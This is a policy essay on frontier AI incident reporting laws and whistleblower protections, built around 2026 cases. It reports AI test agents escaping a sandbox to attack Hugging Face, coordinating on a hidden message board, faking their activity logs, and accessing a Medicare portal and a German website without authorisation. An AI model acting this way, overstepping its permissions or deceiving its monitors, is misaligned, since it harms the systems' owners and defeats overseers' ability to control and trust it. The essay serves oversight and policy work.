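A developer may hear about an incident from its own monitoring, a victim or a newspaper. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users where to report problems. Someone with the authority to declare an incident should always be on duty. The Frontier Model Forum says companies respond better if they have written a plan, rehearsed how to escalate an alarm, and already know whom to call outside the company.

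Staff should then stop the harm by halting the model and cancelling any passwords it used. They should copy the records before wiping or restarting a machine, unless the delay would let the harm continue. In August 2026, an industry coalition proposed a reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its members would keep the instructions an AI agent received, a log of its actions, and the permissions and credentials it held, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

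Developers need to keep these records long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. In August 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had gained access to a Medicare portal in June. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine. Developers should also store a copy where their agents can't reach it, because agents that attacked the model host Hugging Face in July faked parts of their activity logs.

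The developer should warn anyone whose systems or data the incident affected as soon as it can identify them, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. A victim can immediately use a list of times, accounts and network addresses. The notice to authorities can be almost as short, provided it separates what the developer knows from what it suspects. If several authorities are entitled to a notice, the developer can write one factual account and adapt it to each authority's form.

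Someone who didn't run the failed system should lead the investigation, and it should cover managers' decisions as well as the technical cause. The developer can publish the findings once nobody can reuse the method, and send other developers the general lesson sooner. Somebody has to check months later that the promised repairs were made.

### What triggers a report

The four schemes below differ most in which incidents are reportable. SAFE was still a draft, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

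| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | Exempt from public records requests; officials may pass reports to other parts of government; yearly anonymised summary |
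| RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred; 24 hours in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Wider access to reports than in California, according to the New York State Senate; yearly public report on AI safety |
| EU Code | A model's involvement, known or reasonably suspected, in a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
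| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access to someone else's system, a breach of confidential information, continued probing of a live target after the operator suspects it is unauthorised, and certain near misses | Affected organisations as soon as possible; SAFE within 4 business days | Affected organisations and SAFE | First report confidential; preliminary public report within 30 days when appropriate |

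The California Legislature defined the four incidents narrowly:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

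In California, the theft of even the most capable model's weights would not have to be reported unless someone was hurt. In Europe, the same theft would have to be reported within five days. Late amendments to the California bill limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

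New York's legislators also scaled back their bill. The original covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The final act instead uses California's four categories, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

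New York's reporting period starts earlier. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, adds that a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, so a developer can't gain time by leaving its inquiry unfinished.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* calls for reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the first report identifies the victims, the harm, the model and the chain of events as far as the developer knows them. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code defines a near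 miss but doesn't require a separate report of one, and reports include data on near misses only where it helps explain a serious incident.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Each year, the office must also produce an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymity will be hard to maintain if there are only one or two incidents.

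SAFE is the broadest of the four, but it binds nobody yet. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft on 4 August, and contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the draft as a request for comments, not a finished specification. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft, members would also warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance behind it.

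### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that they were probably its own. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that OpenAI accepted responsibility publicly on 21 July and that Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller reports on 26 August.

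The victim publicly disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI, the developer, did. OpenAI had said in a survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it was improving its incident response programmes, including procedures specific to AI safety. Eight months later, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to learn that its own agents had carried it out.

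Counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the four schemes give these results:

| Scheme | In force in July? | Did the breach qualify? | Deadline for first report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to state officials | 4 August, if it had qualified | No report was due |
| RAISE Act | No | Probably not, since the categories match California's | 23 July | Nothing was due |
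| EU Code | Yes | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| SAFE | No, the draft appeared in August | Yes | 24 July | Nothing was due |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California requires hacked companies to reveal a data breach, but doesn't require the developer whose model did the hacking to disclose it publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

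#### California's threshold

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

This is mostly because of the harm requirements. No deaths or injuries are known, and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage, so deception is the only one of the four categories that could apply.

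The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's claim that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so agents that falsified their logs were arguably deceiving their developer in a way the test wasn't meant to provoke. OpenAI could still argue that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the category also requires, though that requirement is vague enough to support either side.

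Snow gave his view 16 days before METR's account of the faked logs appeared. Officials may have known about them already, but the timing shows a weakness in the law. Whether an incident is reportable can depend on facts that only an investigation would uncover, and the developer is the first to judge whether to report it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

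State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, but since the breach they have called for a stronger SB 53.

#### What Europe received

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The Code gives a developer five days to report, counted from the day it learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI's slow discovery did not reduce the time it had. If the five days had started when the attack ended on 13 July, they would have expired before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

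A report to the AI Office gives officials details that the public doesn't get. But GovAI notes that the European rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. Other developers, such as Anthropic or Google, might therefore learn nothing from even an excellent report.

#### What the outside investigators could not see

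METR and Redwood produced the best independent account of how the agents behaved. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. According to Mission Local, they didn't examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew at the time either. These are the questions a regulator would most need to ask. If staff saw a warning in May and continued testing, the main lesson might be about management more than agents.

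OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in when no law required it. But because of the limits they accepted, their reports can't clear the company of ignoring warnings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and he can pursue questions that the outsiders agreed to avoid.

### Cases that came out later

The Hugging Face breach became public quickly because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI did not discover this until August and told the government on 10 September. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, so the government was both the victim and the authority.

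OpenAI gave that warning at least 10 days after the discovery, or 40 days after if it made the discovery at the start of August. Even a 10-day delay would exceed the limits of 72 hours in New York, four business days under SAFE and five days for a cybersecurity breach under the Code, if each scheme applied. It could fall within California's 15-day limit, but the case probably would not have met the state's harm requirement.

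Another OpenAI incident, which the company hadn't disclosed, took even longer to emerge. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that it had three breaches from a misconfigured test environment run by a contractor, according to Lau and colleagues. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, while the Hugging Face breach dominated the news. The timing suggests that public attention helped prompt a disclosure that SB 53 had not. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have stayed silent, since a rival's accident is a good reason for a company to search its own records.

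Meta and Google also disclosed breaches from tests that contractors ran. Neither had reported one when KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, and KQED warned then, correctly, that their silence didn't mean nothing had happened. A regulator relying on voluntary announcements in late July would have thought only two companies had a problem.

Testing by contractors can delay reporting further, because the contractor may notice an escape before the developer does, and SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Developers should therefore require contractors to report any contact with an outside system within a day. Under SAFE's draft, a company that believed its agents were attacking a simulation could offer this as an explanation, but it would still have to report the incident.

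### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that existing rules don't reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other companies learn from them. The 2026 cases show why it makes each of its seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Gap in the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California received no mandatory report of the Hugging Face breach because the harm was too small |
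| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face and contractor cases happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing who was behind it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI found the Medicare access about two months after it happened |
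| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Disclosure exposed companies to investigations that silent companies avoided |
| Require plans for repairs, check them, and share the lessons | The voluntary investigation excluded OpenAI's repairs |

The recommendation on attribution may matter as much as the more prominent one on near misses. Poor record-keeping can postpone any deadline that starts when an incident is discovered. If each agent had carried an identifier that a victim could look up, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI during the attack. The developer's network would need to add the identifier outside the agent's control, because it would help less if the agent could remove it.

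Independent investigation would fill the largest gap, but GovAI leaves open how serious an incident must be to warrant it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. CSET's proposal would combine compulsory and voluntary reports with a simple form for the public. Unlike METR, a permanent agency could begin work without first negotiating a contract with the company under investigation.

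### The Frontier Model Forum's warnings

The Forum is more cautious. In its May 2026 brief, it warned that broad definitions would overwhelm officials with reports and that vague ones would lead companies to report different things. It wanted companies to report near misses mostly through voluntary channels. That month OpenAI, a Forum member, detected irregular activity, and according to Reuters its agents hijacked the German website.

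The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable if "near miss" covers everything odd. Suppose a developer's agents perform 100,000 test tasks a month, and in 1% of them an agent tries something it has no permission to do. Reporting every attempt would produce 1,000 reports a month. If an official needs two days to examine each report, an office with five officials who each work 20 days a month can examine only 50.

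A reporting trigger can be much narrower and still cover near misses. Legislators could require a report whenever an agent reaches an outside organisation's system without permission or a model's weights leave the developer's control. That would cover the Hugging Face, Medicare, German website and contractor test cases without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Reporting of blocked attempts could remain voluntary, and developers would give only monthly totals. The cases support GovAI's position on whether to require reports of near misses, and the Forum's on how precisely to define them.

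They give less support to leaving the reporting of serious near misses to voluntary channels. Companies had such a channel through the Forum, but outsiders still learned of several cases only after a victim or a journalist spoke. The companies may have warned one another privately, but that wouldn't have told Medicare's staff that someone had entered their portal.

#### Deadlines

The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause, because hurried reports would then be unreliable. This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation within 72 hours, but neither California nor the EU requires one. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The EU Code leaves the root cause out of the first report and lets developers record what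 they don't know yet.

The Hugging Face case fits this division. OpenAI announced its involvement one day after discovering it, but took 37 days to publish a full report. A single deadline of five days would have produced a poor investigation, while one of 37 days would have left other developers uninformed for too long. SAFE's schedule is sensible because a confidential report is due in four business days, a preliminary factual account within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90.

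Extra reports are useful only if someone can act on them, as the Forum also points out. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and said it would need even more of the exceptional technical experts it had begun to hire. An American agency that received reports from every state would need similar expertise before the first serious report arrived.

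#### Legal exposure

Fear of legal trouble, which discourages rivals from warning each other, can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. The fear has a basis, since OpenAI's disclosure led to a state investigation and demands from Congress for records. SAFE's draft contains no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose something damaging. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But Nvidia helped write the draft, and the companies with the most to disclose haven't joined.

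Suppose that reporting a near miss would cost a company $4 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out and costs it $15 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $3 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. Adding SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, payable only if the incident comes out, raises the expected cost of silence to just $3.2 million. A safe harbour that halved the cost of reporting to $2 million would make reporting cheaper than silence. A $10 million fine, the maximum before California's legislators reduced it, would also make reporting cheaper.

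A safe harbour should prevent anyone from using a company's prompt admission as evidence of fault. It shouldn't excuse the underlying conduct, and it should lapse if the company delays its report or conceals something. For example, a company that reported an intrusion within a few days of discovering it would keep the protection, but not if it waited a month. The Medicare delay shows why a pilot needs its own deadline.

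SAFE's founders compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets aviation workers report problems confidentially. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. NASA's system collects voluntary accounts, while investigators with legal powers usually examine flight recorders after a crash. SAFE would gather both kinds of evidence but could not compel a company to provide either.

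### Bills in Congress

The United States had no federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents as of December 2026. The main proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, jointly developed and introduced on 23 July. It would require companies training frontier models to report safety incidents, publish plans for managing severe risks, and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a vote in December.

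The two sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte, have since diverged. Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her version would override only state laws that were less strict, whereas her office had said the original would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Politico reported that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

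Other proposals covered parts of the problem:

| Proposal | What it would do about incidents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (Senator Mark Warner) | Create a voluntary reporting system and a framework for testing models before release | Introduced on 21 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Require developers to be able to slow or shut down powerful systems; it targets containment, not reporting | Introduced on 23 July |
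| House version of the annual defence bill | Create a programme for reporting AI incidents and flaws across the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers | Passed the House in July by 216 votes to 212 |

Warner's voluntary system would have the same weakness as the informal arrangements of 2026, because a company that wanted to keep an incident quiet could choose not to use it. The defence bill is more likely to become law, since Congress passes one almost every year, but it would cover the Pentagon's own AI, not developers' private tests. House and Senate negotiators still had to settle the final text.

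The November elections improved the prospects for compulsory reporting. Democrats won both chambers and said they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond, but it has no stated power to compel companies to cooperate. Trahan's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January, and she would then have to reintroduce it.

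SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Developers could then satisfy the state rule by following the federal one, which would spare them duplicate reports. A developer that chose this route and broke the federal rule would also violate California law.

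## When employees disclose

When a company leaves a failed test or an incident out of its reports, some of its employees usually know. They could tell someone with the power to act, but their contracts forbid them to share much of what they know, and their employer often controls a large part of their wealth.

### What binds an employee

An employee's NDA usually continues after she leaves, and it can cover safety tests as well as training methods. Trade secret law also applies to her, and she can be prosecuted for taking files, as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding was.

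A non-disparagement agreement goes further than an NDA because it forbids even criticism that reveals nothing secret. Someone who has signed one can't safely tell a journalist that her former employer is reckless, even if she relies only on what the company has published.

AI companies also pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Anyone who resigns or loses their job normally forfeits the unvested shares, so speaking out can be expensive even if the company never sues.

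In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms made departing employees' vested shares conditional on a promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested shares. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

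That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They said OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and had made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

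- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an expert independent organisation
- to let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

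A company can grant the first request with little risk to its legitimate secrets. The fourth is much harder to accept, because the employee herself might decide whether the other routes had failed.

### From the manager to the press

California lets employees choose between internal and official routes, so they don't have to go to a manager before a regulator. The table applies to employees of large frontier developers in the state.

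| Route | Protection | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | No retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of law; safety staff may also report a catastrophic danger | Her identity, but no secrets leave the company |
| Internal channel | The same, and she can report anonymously | Possibly her identity, if only a few people have opened the file she describes |
| Board | Directors receive a summary of the channel's reports each quarter; a direct approach probably has the same protection as telling a manager | Her identity, to people who work closely with the executives she may be accusing |
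| Regulator | No retaliation, and immunity under trade secret law if she reports a suspected violation in confidence | Secrets, to a few officials |
| Legislator | Covers a public body holding a hearing or inquiry; a private conversation is less certain | Secrets, possibly to everyone if the hearing is public |
| Press | None under SB 53 | Everything she hands over, to rivals and attackers as well |

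Employees can still say a lot in public if they stick to opinions. Mikita Balesni posted in September 2026 that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed both men three weeks later, but says it did not dismiss them for speaking out.

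### What the law protects

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including a false public statement about catastrophic risk. For a catastrophic danger that involves no violation, it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it isn't clear whether this group is a small safety team or everyone who works on information security. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

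The danger also has to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

Large developers must run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share quarterly summaries with officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if the company identifies her, she is protected only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief.

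An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once she shows that her report contributed to it, the company has to prove that it would have treated her the same way anyway. This matters because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as large.

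Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people aren't liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers anyone, including contractors and testers, but it doesn't excuse breaking into files or prevent dismissal. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee.

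From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as any of their relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. This protection comes closest to the letter's fourth request, but the directive covers only breaches of law, and an engineer employed in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce.

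Connecticut's SB 5, whose whistleblower rules took effect on 1 October 2026, applies to frontier developers that do business in the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these developers may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that lets them punish a whistleblower, or an employee in charge of catastrophic risks who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also have an internal reporting channel (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026).

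Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor, then sue if the department didn't act, and win reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

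In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it first.

The gaps are easiest to see by type of worker:

| Rule | Safety staff | Other employees | Contractors | Outside testers |
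|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Violations and catastrophic dangers | Violations | No, unless a court treats them as employees | No |
| Connecticut | Catastrophic dangers | Those who meet the state's existing definition of a whistleblower | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| US trade secret immunity | Suspected violations | Suspected violations | Suspected violations | Suspected violations |
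| EU | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of the AI Act | Violations they learn of through work |
| Federal bill | Violations, weaknesses and specific dangers | The same | The same | Unclear if another organisation employs them |

It makes little sense for a law to protect employees who disclose but leave out the contractors and testers whom developers rely on to look for dangers. Until legislators correct this, testers depend on the reporting clause in their contracts.

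### Whether companies' own channels work

In a survey published in November 2025, OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs weren't public, and Z.ai preferred not to answer (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Anthropic had publicly described its three main reporting channels, though, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* later reported that the company was preparing to publish the policy.

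OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024 and revised its policy on raising concerns in January 2026. The new version treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier companies. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, had advised OpenAI on the revision, so it was partly judging its own suggestions.

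There is almost no evidence of whether staff use these channels. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their policies, found that no major AI company published data on outcomes. It also reports that three-quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem internally. This suggests that people usually try internal channels first, but it doesn't show how often that works, because someone whose company fixed the problem would have had less reason to go to the SEC. A developer could, without revealing anyone's identity, publish the number of reports each year, how long it took to resolve them, and how many led to a change.

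### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked Korbak, Balesni and another safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking secret model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. Security officers found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

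OpenAI says that three researchers who lost their jobs, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part in the decision. The three deny sharing secrets and say they never received a written explanation, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says she was told the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

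OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The dismissals don't prove that voluntary oversight fails, though Koch (2026) treats them as proof in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. A company with good oversight would also dismiss people who leaked its designs. But whichever side is right, the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to outside organisations. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so, and he wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. Such rules would also help a company show that a dismissal was fair.

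SB 53 would probably not have protected the contacts with Greenblatt or METR, because neither is a public authority or someone inside the company. It might protect the concerns the three raised internally, if a court accepted that losing the ability to monitor models is a specific and substantial danger. The 2024 letter had asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation, and METR was close to being one.

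### When speaking out helps

An employee may be the only person outside management who can see that a public report is false. California regulators read what the developer chose to send them, and readers of a system card can't tell that it omits a test they have never heard of. Staff also have influence that outsiders lack. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to staff criticism partly because they fear losing the people they need.

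A single employee often sees only part of the evidence. She may not know that colleagues fixed a problem and reran the test that had failed. If any employee can publish, the most alarmed one decides for everyone. Disclosure can also do harm even when the worry is justified. In September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but worried about starting a race towards models nobody can monitor. Someone who leaked such a design to warn the public would also tell rivals that it works.

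These objections are much stronger against publication than against a confidential report, which an official can check before anyone else sees it. The law should therefore let employees, contractors and testers report serious dangers to officials even when no law has been broken, and protect disclosure to the press only as a last resort. Officials also need to be able to act on these reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. If officials can do nothing, an employee has a better argument for going public.

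### A missing test

Suppose an engineer who maintains a large developer's computers in California reads in its new system card that testers found no way past the safeguards on biological weapons. But she remembers an internal record in which 9 of 60 attempts succeeded.

She should first check which version of the model failed, using only files she is authorised to open. If the developer then repaired the safeguards and the new version passed, the card may be incomplete without being false. If the released version failed, she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has misled the public about a catastrophic risk.

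An employee outside the safety team who thinks a model is dangerous should report any false statement the developer has made about it as a violation. SB 53 may not protect her if she reports only the danger, but it protects any employee who reasonably reports a violation.

| Whom she tells | What she may say | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, then the internal channel | Which sentence looks false, and which test contradicts it | A reference to the record on the company's system |
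| Board's safety committee | The same, with the dates she raised it and the replies | A one-page summary, sent through company systems |
| Her own lawyer | Everything relevant, in confidence | Records she may lawfully open; she should ask before copying any |
| Attorney general | The false sentence, the test result, and who can confirm it | The card and the minimum needed to identify the test, without the prompts that worked |
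| Legislator | That the law should require developers to list every relevant test | None, unless a formal inquiry asks and her lawyer agrees |
| Press | Her opinion of the published card, such as that it should give the number of attempts | None |

She shouldn't forward the record to a personal account or photograph it, because this would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her, and the attorney general can demand the original. If the model is already on sale, she shouldn't wait for the quarterly summary to reach the board. A week is long enough for her manager to explain a missing test, and she can go to the attorney general sooner if people may be in danger.

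A contractor's employee has the same immunity from trade secret claims as a developer's employee when she gives evidence to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from ending her assignment in response. She should have her lawyer make the report and ask the attorney general to keep her name confidential.
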